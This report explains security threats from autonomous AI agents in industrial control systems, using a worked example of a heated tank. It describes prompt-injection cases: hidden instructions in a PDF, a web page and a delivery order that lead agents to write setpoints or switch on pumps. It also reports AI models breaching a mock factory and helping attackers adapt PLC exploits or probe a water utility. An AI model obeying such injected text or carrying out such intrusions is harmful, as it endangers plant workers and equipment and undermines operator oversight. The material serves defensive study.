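# Security threats from autonomous AI agents in industrial human–machine collaboration

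## Industrial control, AI agents and the people who work with them

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the controllers, sensors, networks and operator stations that run an industrial process, such as refining oil, treating water or assembling cars. It is one branch of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, including door locks and building heating. Most OT software follows fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance, but in 2025 and 2026 vendors released products that connect AI agents to it. An agent, or agentic AI system, is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by observing, planning and acting through tools. Many of these new agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and work beside operators, engineers and robots.

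An AI agent that goes wrong in a plant may overheat a tank, while one in an office may send a bad email or delete a file. The damage in a plant depends mostly on how much of the plant's systems the agent can access and what safeguards limit its actions.

### A heated tank

This example uses an invented plant with a single tank. The tank holds 1,000 litres of a water-like product, which a 50 kW heater keeps at 70 °C. The product spoils above 78 °C. An alarm sounds at 85 °C, and a safety trip shuts the heater off at 95 °C. An AI agent may write setpoints (the values a controller has to hold) from 60 to 80 °C. Some of the agent's actions need an operator's approval first. Near the tank, a robot arm loads drums beside a worker.

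A litre of water needs roughly 4.2 kJ to warm by one degree, so the full tank needs 4,200 kJ per degree. At full power the heater delivers 50 kJ each second, so the tank warms by one degree every 84 seconds, ignoring heat lost through the walls.

| Temperature | What happens there | Time from 70 °C at full power |
|---|---|---|
| 78 °C | Above this, the product spoils | about 11 minutes |
| 80 °C | The agent's permitted range ends | 14 minutes |
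| 85 °C | The alarm sounds | 21 minutes |
| 95 °C | The safety trip acts | 35 minutes |

The agent's permitted range extends two degrees past the point where the product spoils. The agent can therefore command a setpoint of 79 °C, which ruins the batch within about a quarter of an hour without triggering the alarm or the trip.

### From the sensor to the business network

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor sends a measurement to a controller. The controller works out a correction from the measurement and the setpoint, and an actuator, such as a valve or a switch, makes the correction. At the tank, the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment by fixed logic. Loops like this run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, without anyone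 approving each cycle. People supervise the loops from an operator display (HMI), where they watch the process and change setpoints.

Plants with many control loops add supervisory software. SCADA gathers plant data and sends commands to controllers, and it suits long-distance pipelines, power grids and water networks. Refineries and chemical works more often use a distributed control system (DCS), which does much the same job within one site. In one SCADA layout in NIST's guide, the control centre polls field devices every few seconds or every minute and can send them new setpoints.

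Changing a setpoint is the obvious way for an agent to interfere with a process. The agent needs no access to the PLC's code, because the PLC works towards whatever setpoint it receives. A single change can also affect other loops, since engineers sometimes nest loops so that the value in one determines the setpoint of another.

The historian, a database of past measurements, and the company's ordinary business network sit above the supervisory software. Engineers often link the business network to the control system so that managers can see production. The Purdue Model is the usual map of these layers. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with seven partner bodies. This guidance matches typical uses of AI to each level of the model.

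| Purdue level | Equipment | At the tank | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, heater | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | PLC that holds 70 °C | Small predictive models that flag anomalies |
| 2 | SCADA, DCS, operator displays | Screen for watching and changing the setpoint | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Historians and other site-wide systems | Records of past batches | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
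| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders and delivery dates | Language models and agents, for workflow and data analysis |

On this map, language models stay at the top, and any plant data they use comes from copies held outside the control network. Several products now on sale do not follow this layout.

### Protections that act on their own

An interlock is one of two kinds of protection that work without waiting for the supervisory software. It is fixed logic that blocks or stops an unsafe action regardless of any command from a person or software. For example, it can keep a heater off while its tank is empty.

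A safety instrumented system is a separate system that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It typically has its own sensors, logic unit and final elements, such as valves or breakers. The trip at 95 °C is one such system and needs no agent, operator or working network.

How separate the safety system is from the rest of the control system varies from plant to plant. According to NIST, engineers historically kept the two physically and logically apart, but some modern designs let them communicate, and some combine them in one device from one vendor. Anyone connecting an agent to such a plant has to find out whether the agent can reach the safety system over the network.

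Even a perfectly isolated safety system acts only on the limits its designers chose, and the tank has no limit set at 78 °C. CISA and ASD's ACSC say a language model "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because it may be unreliable and may produce plausible but false information.

### The agent's loop and its tools

*Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) divides an agentic system into perception, cognition, planning, execution and memory. At the tank, an engineer might give the agent the goal of having the product at 70 °C by two o'clock while using as little energy as possible. The agent reads the current temperature and the production schedule. The language model draws up a plan, say to let the tank cool to 62 °C and reheat it in time. The agent then issues a tool call, a request to outside software, to write a setpoint of 62 °C.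 It stores the result in memory along with the earlier steps, reads the temperature again and repeats the loop.

A PLC produces the same output whenever it receives the same inputs in the same state, but a language model may not, because its developers usually build some randomness into it. An engineer therefore learns less from one successful test of an agent than from one successful test of a PLC.

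The model produces only text, which other software has to turn into action. Much of the new plant software does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that agents use to find and call outside tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and its latest version dates from 28 July 2026, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three components: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent and enforces its permissions. Each server offers the tools of one system, such as a database or a SCADA package. The host starts a separate client for each server, and that client communicates only with that server. Servers are not supposed to read the whole conversation or see into one another. Only the host has access to information from all the connected systems,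 so it has to enforce any security rule that spans two of them.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the steps of a call. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each one's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client sends the request to the server and passes the result back to the model. If the request fails because a value is out of range, the client should also pass on the error message so that the model can adjust the value and retry. This is convenient but slightly worrying at the tank, because an agent whose request for 82 °C fails may then try 80 °C.

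The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them without a person choosing each one. It also says that a person "should" always be able to deny a call, which is a recommendation, since the document uses "must" for requirements. Whether an operator sees a confirmation prompt depends on who built the host application and how the plant set it up.

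MCP has spread quickly in plant software. In July 2025 the software company HighByte announced what it called the first industrial MCP server, which offers plant data pipelines to agents as tools (*HighByte Releases Industrial MCP Server for Agentic AI*, 2025). The OPC Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for describing industrial equipment to software, said in April 2026 that it would convert all of its 430-plus industry models into formats suited to agents and MCP.

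ETM professional control's *WinCC OA MCP Server* connects AI assistants to a working SCADA system. One of its sample requests changes a pump's setpoint. The guide warns that changes directly affect connected industrial processes and explains how to leave out the tools that write values, but its own minimal configuration includes one of them. It describes no approval step, so any confirmation has to come from the application that connects to the server. Siemens shows the same server as the link between factory data and language models in the cloud, which means a language model at the top of the Purdue Model can reach level 2.

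### From advice to direct control

In the mildest form of deployment, an agent only advises operators, though it still influences the plant when they believe it. In March 2026 Honeywell launched Experion Operations Assistant, which monitors a plant and warns its operators of developing trouble (Honeywell, 2026). Chevron and TotalEnergies had piloted it, TotalEnergies at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas (Controls, Drives & Automation, *AI-assisted control room pilot*, 2025). According to company figures in *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026), it predicted alarm incidents an average of five to 10 minutes ahead during the pilots. At the tank, where full heating spoils the product in 11 minutes, a warning that far ahead would be useful but would leave operators little time to check whether it was right.

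Next comes the agent that proposes a setpoint and waits for approval. CISA and ASD's ACSC favour this arrangement and advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The approver can also be a program. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe a design for recovering from faults in which the language model never has authority to execute anything. It proposes an action *â*, and a separate validator computes a verdict

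*z* = *V*(*x*, *â*, *K*, *M*)

from the state of the plant *x*, the proposed action, stored knowledge about the plant *K* and a model of its behaviour *M*. The action goes ahead only if *z* is "accept". Otherwise the model receives the reason for the rejection and tries again, up to a fixed limit, after which an engineered fallback takes over. Ordinary controllers, interlocks and safety systems stay as they were.

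The validator can be either symbolic or a simulation. A symbolic validator checks a proposal against the structure of the plant, for example whether the named equipment exists and whether the next operating state is reachable. It is fast and takes little compute, but it cannot detect that a temperature is out of reach because the cooling is already at its maximum. A simulation can detect this, but it takes longer.

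Both might still accept 79 °C for the tank, because the value is within the permitted range and the heater can reach it. They would reject it only if someone had added the spoilage limit to the criteria. Vyas and colleagues provide two simulated plants for testing such validators but report no performance figures, so they have not yet shown that the approach works in a real plant.

Some agents already change setpoints or control equipment directly without approval. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, and operators intervened much less often. The agents learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error) in a simulator of the plant and are not language models. Yokogawa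 then integrated them with the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Such controllers use process data rather than text, so false measurements are a more obvious way to mislead them than hostile text.

Honeywell's control-room platform, Experion Cognition, makes corrective setpoint changes itself through the plant's controllers in its "advanced autonomous configurations", according to Magazine Industry USA's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition platform*. SME Channels' *Honeywell unveils AI-powered Experion Cognition* describes the platform as acting on behalf of the operator.

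Other agents write the code that will run a process but never act on the process while it is running. Siemens (2026) released its Eigen Engineering Agent on 20 April 2026, after pilots with more than 100 companies. The agent works inside the software that engineers use to program Siemens controllers, where it writes PLC code, builds operator displays and configures devices. It checks its own output before an engineer reviews it. Siemens says it is two to five times as fast as manual work. A wrong setpoint shows up within minutes, but when an agent writes the code, an error in the logic behind the 85 °C alarm could go unnoticed until the tank overheats.

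An agent may also direct collaborative robots, which are designed to share a workspace with people instead of working behind a fence. NIST describes manufacturing cells in which a supervisory computer oversees a machine controller and a robot controller. An agent would take over some of that computer's decisions. At the tank, it would choose which drum to load next and when, while the robot's controller would move the arm and keep it a safe distance from the worker.

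### Working together

Human–machine collaboration means dividing a job between people and machines so that each does the part it does better. In a control room, for example, an AI agent can follow hundreds of trends at once, while the operator may know that a tank's thermometer has been reading two degrees low. Honeywell calls its version "human-autonomy teaming", which Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024) describes as a human-centred partnership between people and AI.

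Industry 5.0 is the policy name for a similar idea. The European Commission adopted the term in 2021 to describe industry that values workers, sustainability and resilience alongside productivity. The earlier slogan, Industry 4.0, was mainly about connecting machines and data. Neither term specifies an architecture, and a plant can claim to follow either one while giving its operators very little say.

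Collaboration changes the security problem because people can affect whether a command is carried out. An operator can stop a bad action that every automatic check has let through, but can also approve one. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment by hand when the AI fails.

### Threats, vulnerabilities, hazards and accidents

Security specialists and safety engineers both study how plants come to harm, but they focus on different problems. CISA and ASD's ACSC define safety in terms of physical harm to people or property, and security in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. A thief who copies the recipe for the tank's product breaches security without endangering anyone, while a heater switch that sticks shut is a safety problem even if no one has attacked the plant.

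This report uses four terms for the steps from cause to harm. A threat is a possible cause of harm, such as a rival who wants the batch ruined or an agent that misjudges its task with no rival involved. A vulnerability is a weakness through which a threat can take effect, such as a write range that extends to 80 °C for a product that spoils above 78 °C. A hazard is a physical condition that can hurt someone or damage something, such as 1,000 litres of liquid at 90 °C or a moving arm within reach of a worker. An accident is the harmful event, such as the liquid scalding someone or the arm striking a worker.

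The distinction matters when someone proposes a remedy. Lowering the agent's upper temperature limit to 77 °C would close one vulnerability, but the rival would still want the batch ruined, and the liquid would still be hot enough to scald.

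## How the threats differ from those to conventional control systems

Attackers were damaging industrial equipment through its control systems years before anyone connected an AI agent to a plant, but such attacks are still rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. An attacker needs access to the network, knowledge of the devices' protocols and of the process, and a way to sustain the damage long enough to matter. These requirements are part of what makes the attacks difficult, and an AI agent working in the plant already meets most of them.

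### How a conventional attack proceeds

Attackers first need a way into the industrial network. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 44 per cent of respondents named devices reachable from the internet as an initial way in, up from 33 per cent in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Supply chains (30 per cent) and removable media such as USB drives (24 per cent) had also become more common routes. Some groups do little except break in. Dragos, an industrial security company, tracks one called Sylvanite that passes its access to other attackers, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026).

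The attacker then has to send commands that the equipment accepts. Controllers from different manufacturers often use different protocols, and a malformed command usually does nothing.

Knowing which command to send is harder than sending it. An intruder who sets the example tank to 100 °C will ruin the batch, but an alarm will alert the operators after 21 minutes. An intruder who has learned that the product spoils above 78 °C can choose 79 °C, and perhaps nobody will notice until a customer complains. Godse's *Beyond the digital perimeter* argues that industrial attackers usually had more difficulty finding a process engineer who could predict an exploit's physical result than finding the exploit itself. During 2025, Dragos saw several state-aligned groups begin to map control loops, collecting configuration and alarm files that show how a process behaves.

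Even a well-chosen command has to last long enough to do damage, despite interlocks, safety systems and operators who may notice.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, shows how much work it used to take to attack a conventional control system. It entered Iran's isolated Natanz enrichment plant on a USB drive and installed itself on the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that ran the centrifuges. It destroyed centrifuges while showing operators false sensor data, according to *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, by the US consulting firm Booz Allen. Its makers had to know in detail how those centrifuges behaved.

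The attackers behind the Triton malware reached the safety instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, which could have let them disable the plant's last automatic protection. Their code instead made the safety controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed exposed the intrusion. Pipedream is a toolkit with ready-made modules for controllers from several manufacturers. US agencies and security companies disclosed it in 2022, before anyone was known to have used it in an attack. The toolkit supplies the knowledge of protocols, but its user would still need access to the target system and an understanding of the process it controls.

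### What an agent already holds

The tank's agent changes most of these stages for an attacker who can influence what it reads.

| Stage | Attacker working from outside | Attacker working through the tank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Breaks in through an exposed device, a supplier or a USB drive | Gets text or data in front of an agent that already has a connection |
| Device protocol | Learns it or obtains a toolkit | Leaves it to the MCP server, which turns a plain request into a device command |
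| Process knowledge | Steals files and studies them | Relies on an agent that can read the recipe, the schedule and past batches |
| Physical effect | Has to get past limits, alarms and operators | Faces the same obstacles, but starts with permission to write 60 to 80 °C |

An attacker has less control when working through an AI agent than when attacking a conventional control system. Stuxnet's makers decided exactly what the centrifuges would do and when. Someone who plants a misleading sentence in a maintenance log cannot be sure that the agent will read it, treat it as true or respond as intended. Manipulating an agent is therefore a poor way to carry out precisely timed sabotage, but it better suits an attacker who can try many times with little effort and would be satisfied with any expensive result.

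The number of plants with such an agent is uncertain, and some owners do not know whether their own plants have one. In the SANS survey, 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the deployments in operation, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26 per cent. Michael Hoffman, the survey's author, attributes this uncertainty to the fact that different companies supply the AI platform, host it and make the automation equipment, and none of them documents whether the combination can send commands.

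Similarly, only 11.9 per cent of respondents to a second survey had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). Nozomi sells OT security products and co-sponsored the research, so it had a commercial interest in finding plants unprepared. Both surveys also cover AI in general, including predictive models that no one could mislead with text.

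### Where an agent differs from a controller

The tank's PLC can only treat the reading 70.3 as a number. An attacker can use incoming data to take over a conventional device, but only through a programming error, which the manufacturer can in principle correct. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026), which draws on a report by the technology company Cisco, describes an example from office software. An attacker hid instructions in an issue, a kind of public bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent read the issue through an MCP server and then leaked data from private code repositories. Researchers have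 also demonstrated an injection in a SCADA setting.

Engineers also cannot determine how an agent will behave by inspecting its files. Stuxnet had to alter the code on its target PLCs, and it hid the changes from the engineers' software because a comparison with a trusted copy would have revealed them. An agent can start writing harmful setpoints because of something it read, while every file on its server is exactly as the vendor delivered it. Its behaviour can also change when a vendor updates a model in the cloud, even if nobody at the plant has touched anything. CISA and ASD's ACSC leave open whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

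Many agents keep a memory, so a single piece of false information can cause damage for a long time. PLCs also have memory, such as timers, counters and stored values, but an engineer can list every item and what it does. An agent's memory may consist of notes in ordinary language. Suppose the tank's agent reads a false report that the thermometer reading is nine degrees too high, and makes a note of it. The agent raises the setpoint to 79 °C to compensate and spoils the batch. Deleting the report does not delete the agent's note, so the next batch may spoil as well. Restoring the PLC from a backup would not help, because the PLC correctly applied the setpoint it received.

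Longer interactions also give an attacker more chances. Cisco tested attacks spread over several turns of conversation on eight open-weight language models, and success rates reached 92 per cent. The tests did not involve agents running machinery, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a plant agent would fail. The results suggest that a model which resists one hostile message may still comply later in a long session.

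The plant has given the agent the operator's permission to change the tank's setpoint. A contractor who writes in the maintenance log has no such permission, but may get the setpoint changed anyway by writing something that the agent acts on. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. The PLC receives a valid command from an approved source, so it has no basis for rejecting it.

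Confused deputy attacks, which trick a program into misusing its privileges, are much older than language models, but agents make them easier. Tricking conventional software usually requires a flaw in its code, whereas a plausible paragraph may be enough to trick an agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of ordinary machines and users. These logs could show an investigator that the agent changed a setpoint, but not necessarily whose text led it to do so.

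An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking. So can a heater switch, but engineers have decades of records on how switches fail and can design for it. They have no such records for a language model that misinterprets its goal, and it might fail in many more ways than a switch, which can stick open or shut. Its failures may also look like an intrusion, so a security team that finds a strange setpoint in the log will search for an intruder who may not exist.

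### What stays the same

Many industrial protocols do not authenticate the sender because they were designed when control networks had no outside connections. A PLC that uses one will execute any correctly formed command from any machine that can reach it. This remains true when an agent is added, so an attacker who has reached the control network can bypass the agent and write directly to the PLC. Default passwords are another old weakness, and they also affect the agent's own equipment. An intruder who can log in to the agent's MCP server does not need to manipulate the model.

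Hoffman found that the entry points in the 2026 survey were largely the same as those of the year before. Recent damage is consistent with this finding. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* reports that, in the six months before its publication, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. No one has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

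A bad command has the same physical effect whether it comes from a hacked laptop or an AI agent's error. For example, a tank heats at the same rate, and its safety trip responds in the same way.

### Attackers with AI of their own

Much of the news about AI and industrial security concerns attackers who use AI as a tool, which they can do even against a plant that has no AI. These attackers still have to break in, but AI speeds up their work and supplies expertise they lack. An attack on a plant's own agent instead exploits access that the owner granted to the agent. A plant can eliminate the risk to its own agent by switching the agent off, but that doesn't stop attackers from using AI.

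On 6 October 2026, Booz Allen published tests of two advanced AI models in an isolated mock factory at its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The factory had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robot arm. The company gave the models the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives the company set. One run took just over 16 minutes from the first breach of the perimeter to actions in the control zone. In another, a model found the robot arm, gained administrative control and moved it.

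The models recovered from mistakes. One tried to take over the control-room display but edited the wrong version, noticed that the screens had not changed, and found the right one. It also discovered that a single SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. From there it could have sent commands to the controllers while showing false information on the operators' screens. Stuxnet did both, but only after its makers had studied one plant closely.

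Firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual machines slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller at first refused a stop command, and in another run a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. But the models often found another way. They mostly relied on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, and they became harder to detect once they used connections the network already trusted (InfoCom, *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα*, 2026).

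In Booz Allen's tests, people approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect, so the models were not operating alone, although a criminal could give the same approvals just as easily. A more serious limitation is that Booz Allen, which sells security services, chose the objectives and the environment and did not name the models. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* calls for independent replication, and Booz Allen describes the findings as preliminary. Moving an arm or taking over a screen also requires more knowledge of equipment than of a process, so these tasks are a weaker test of whether a model could work out, unaided, that 79 °C would ruin a batch without setting off an alarm.

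Forescout, another security company, tested a narrower task and found it much harder. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one model of PLC and wanted Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to a related model, without source code or the usual debugging tools. *$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Claude succeeded, but that experts had to steer it past several dead ends. The final stage alone cost $535.74 in model usage and took eight and a half hours of session time, spread over several days. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* gives these figures for the whole exploit, which understates the total. Once Claude had solved the central problem, it produced two working demonstrations in 12 minutes.

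The researchers then asked Claude to extend the exploit, and one of its attempts accidentally and permanently destroyed the PLC. A plant's own agent could conceivably make a similar mistake if it had comparable access.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The attacker had shown no prior interest in OT. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude, while mapping the utility's business network, found a server that linked the network to industrial equipment, identified it as important and looked for a way through. Claude compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

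A reasonably good password was enough to stop this attack at the last step. Dragos saw no new ICS-specific capability in it and has not observed autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure anywhere. But it thinks AI found the utility's OT within hours for someone who would otherwise have missed it. From this, Dragos concludes that prevention alone will become less effective and that plants also need monitoring. Dragos sells monitoring, but the Booz Allen results also support this conclusion, because the models kept finding ways around barriers.

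In all three cases, an outside attacker needed less expertise. None involved an attack on an AI agent that a plant had deployed, so they are weak evidence about how easily such an agent could be misled.

### Zones, conduits and permitted connections

Specialists disagree about whether existing industrial standards deal with AI. The main ones are the IEC 62443 series, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) helps to develop. Under these standards, a plant's owner groups equipment with the same security needs into zones and defines the communication paths between them, called conduits. The owner allows only necessary traffic through each conduit.

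In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, says that a plant that follows the standards should have "little risk from embedded AI" because AI without permission to communicate outside its zone will have its traffic blocked. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, a maker of control equipment, says in the same article that AI gives attackers more to aim at but does not fundamentally change how a plant should manage security.

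This is convincing for AI that stays in one zone, such as a small model inside a PLC that flags odd vibrations. It is less convincing for agents that need to cross zones to be useful. The tank's agent reads delivery dates on the business network and writes setpoints to the supervisory system, so the plant has to permit both connections. If someone puts hostile text in a delivery order, the text reaches the agent through one permitted connection and the resulting setpoint leaves through the other. A firewall that checks only which systems are communicating would allow both. The GitHub attack worked in much the same way, since the agent had legitimate access to both the public issue and the private repositories. But that attack involved office software, so it does not show how a plant with well-designed zones would fare.

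Besides zones, IEC 62443 requires owners to give each user and program only the privileges it needs, and to validate inputs that affect control. These requirements help more with what an agent sends than with what it reads. Software can easily check that a setpoint is a number between 60 and 80, but it has no equally dependable way to check that a paragraph in a delivery order is harmless.

Hoffman's recommendations focus on the agent's output, for this reason or a similar one. A plant that follows them would refuse any value beyond the equipment's limits, restrict the speed of changes and raise a flag when a value leaves its usual range. Changes that affect safety would also need a person's approval. At the tank, the equipment's limits would allow 79 °C, but a flag on the normal range would catch it if that range ended at, say, 72 °C. The approval rule might not apply, because a spoiled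 batch is a commercial loss, not a safety problem.

Reynolds is therefore right that the standards can contain much of the damage, but they do not keep hostile content away from an agent that has permission to read it. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells secure remote access, would go further. He would isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment and require a person to approve any change to critical infrastructure. That would resolve most of the disagreement, but it would also remove much of the autonomy that vendors now advertise.

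### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and ASD's ACSC point to a gap on the other side. Current international technical standards for AI, they note, are mostly written for ordinary IT, so a plant owner has OT standards that say little about AI and AI standards that say little about OT. Their own guidance is voluntary and sets out four principles:

1. Understand AI. Owners should learn the risks particular to AI, check that its makers designed it securely, and train staff to verify its output by other means, including separate sensors and their own senses.
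2. Consider AI use in the OT domain. Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should require vendors to disclose where it sits in their products and to let the operator switch it off.
3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks. This covers assigning responsibility, testing AI away from production equipment before using it there, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control.
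4. Embed safety and security practices into AI and AI-enabled OT systems. Owners should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, keep people involved in critical decisions, and plan how to bypass the AI when it fails. The body of the document gives this principle a different title, with "oversight and failsafe" in place of "safety and security".

Most of this would be sensible advice for any new control software. In the recommendation most relevant to agents, the agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system without giving that system standing access back in. An agent at the tank could then study temperatures and suggest a setpoint, but could not write one. WinCC OA's MCP server has a tool for writing values, so it does not fit this design unless the owner removes that tool. Even without that tool, a hostile sentence in a delivery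 order could influence the agent's suggestion, and the operator who reads the suggestion has permission to change the setpoint.

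## Hostile instructions in the text an agent reads

A hostile sentence in a delivery order reaches the language model in the same stream of text as its instructions. The host application assembles this stream before each step. It joins together the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and whatever the tools have returned so far. This combined text is the model's context. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write the choice of the next tool call as a function. In slightly simpler notation, it is

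*T* = *A*(*S*, *U*, *H*, *C*)

where *T* is the tool call, *A* the agent, *S* the system prompt, *U* the user's request, *H* the record of earlier steps and *C* any material from outside. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker cannot touch *S* or *U* but can add words to *C*, and the agent's choice depends on all of them.

Host applications mark where each part of the input begins, and developers train models to prioritize a user's words over a tool's output. But models learn this priority from examples, so it is a strong tendency, not a rule that software enforces. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands and data separately. That fix is not available for language models because they have only one input.

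*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a mismatch of authority, another form of the confused deputy problem. Better recognition of attacks only partly helps. Ying and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7 could often identify an injection when asked about it directly, yet agents still act on such text during a task.

### From a delivery order to a heater

At the example tank, an injection could proceed like this:

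1. Someone with access to a customer's e-mail account adds a sentence to an order, saying that this batch has to be at 79 °C for collection.
2. The agent looks up the day's orders to plan the heating. The host application places the order in the context, next to the operator's goal.
3. The model treats the sentence as a requirement of the job and requests a setpoint of 79 °C. The MCP server checks that the value lies between 60 and 80, and passes it on.
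4. The PLC turns on the heater, and the batch spoils without setting off the alarm.

The sentence in the order does not look like an attack, since customers sometimes specify temperatures. An operator who had to confirm the new setpoint or a host application that compared the value with the recipe could stop the attack at the third step.

### A pump in a mock control system

In July 2025, the pseudonymous security blogger veganmosfet carried out this kind of attack on a small scale, as described in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*. The blogger downloaded an open-source MCP server that lets AI assistants read and write values in Siemens WinCC V8, a SCADA system, and built a simple mock-up to stand in for WinCC. The assistant was Claude Sonnet 4, running in Anthropic's desktop application on the free plan.

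In the scenario, an engineer uses Claude for both the SCADA system and everyday office work, and asks it to summarise a PDF that came by e-mail. The visible text is a routine request for a salary review, but the last line, in small white type on a white background, is an instruction for the assistant to switch on a pump. Claude produced an ordinary summary and also called the tool that writes values, which turned the pump on.

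No confirmation prompt appeared, because the engineer in the scenario had tired of such prompts and earlier clicked "always accept" for this kind of request. That approval covered the tool regardless of why the assistant called it. By approving writes for SCADA work, the engineer had therefore also approved writes prompted by any document the assistant read.

In veganmosfet's demonstration, the pump was only a value in the blogger's own software, and the wrecked machines in the write-up are fictional. A real plant might have had an interlock that kept the pump off, or user rights that blocked the write. The hidden line also named the exact value to change, which an outsider would have to find out. The blogger reports that the attack worked but not how often. The demonstration shows that an e-mail attachment can lead to a write request without any bug in the MCP server, so veganmosfet blames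 the design of current agents.

veganmosfet, in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, extended the test to six models in November 2025. This time a purpose-built agent fetched a web page containing invisible text, and the target was again a pump in a mock SCADA system. The system prompt told the agent to prefer safe, read-only commands, and the description of the writing tool warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. All six models switched on the pump anyway. Four open-weight models, with between 4 and 230 billion parameters, fell for the same text. GPT-4o needed a different one, and GPT-5 took considerably more effort.

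The agent had no permission step, so the tests measured only the models' own resistance. They are also weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because the blogger kept rewriting the text until it worked and did not count the failures. A blunt instruction can fail. In veganmosfet's *Prompt Injection 101 with n8n*, the model GLM-4.6 found a hidden instruction to start the pump, reported it and asked whether to proceed.

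Newer models are also vulnerable to persistent attackers. In veganmosfet's July 2026 blog post *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol*, both models were supposed only to summarise a code repository but also downloaded and ran untrusted code. The blogger had turned off the coding tools' permission checks, and the attacks did not involve an industrial system.

### The channels a plant offers

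Plants produce a great deal of text that an agent might have reason to read.

| Channel | Who can put text there | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Orders, requests, summaries |
| Manuals and data sheets | The manufacturer, or whoever hosts the file | Operating limits and procedures |
| Maintenance tickets and handover notes | Technicians and contractors | Known faults and recent repairs |
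| Alarm text | Engineers and equipment suppliers | What has gone wrong |
| Tag names (labels for measurements and devices) | Engineers and system integrators | Which value belongs to which equipment |
| Logs | Anyone whose input causes an entry | Diagnosis |
| Vendor notices | The vendor, or someone imitating it | Urgent changes |

Alarm text and tag names are the hardest of these for an outsider to edit. Someone who can edit them usually has engineering access already and could do damage more directly. But a supplier's ready-made configuration can bring in hundreds of names and messages that nobody at the plant reads closely, and an agent that asks for a list of tags takes all of them into its context.

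Cutting an agent off from these channels would remove much of its value. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey agents that run computer networks and cloud services, a job that, like plant operation, depends on records. They note that much of the important context is in work orders, manuals and handover notes, which is a large part of why language models suit the work.

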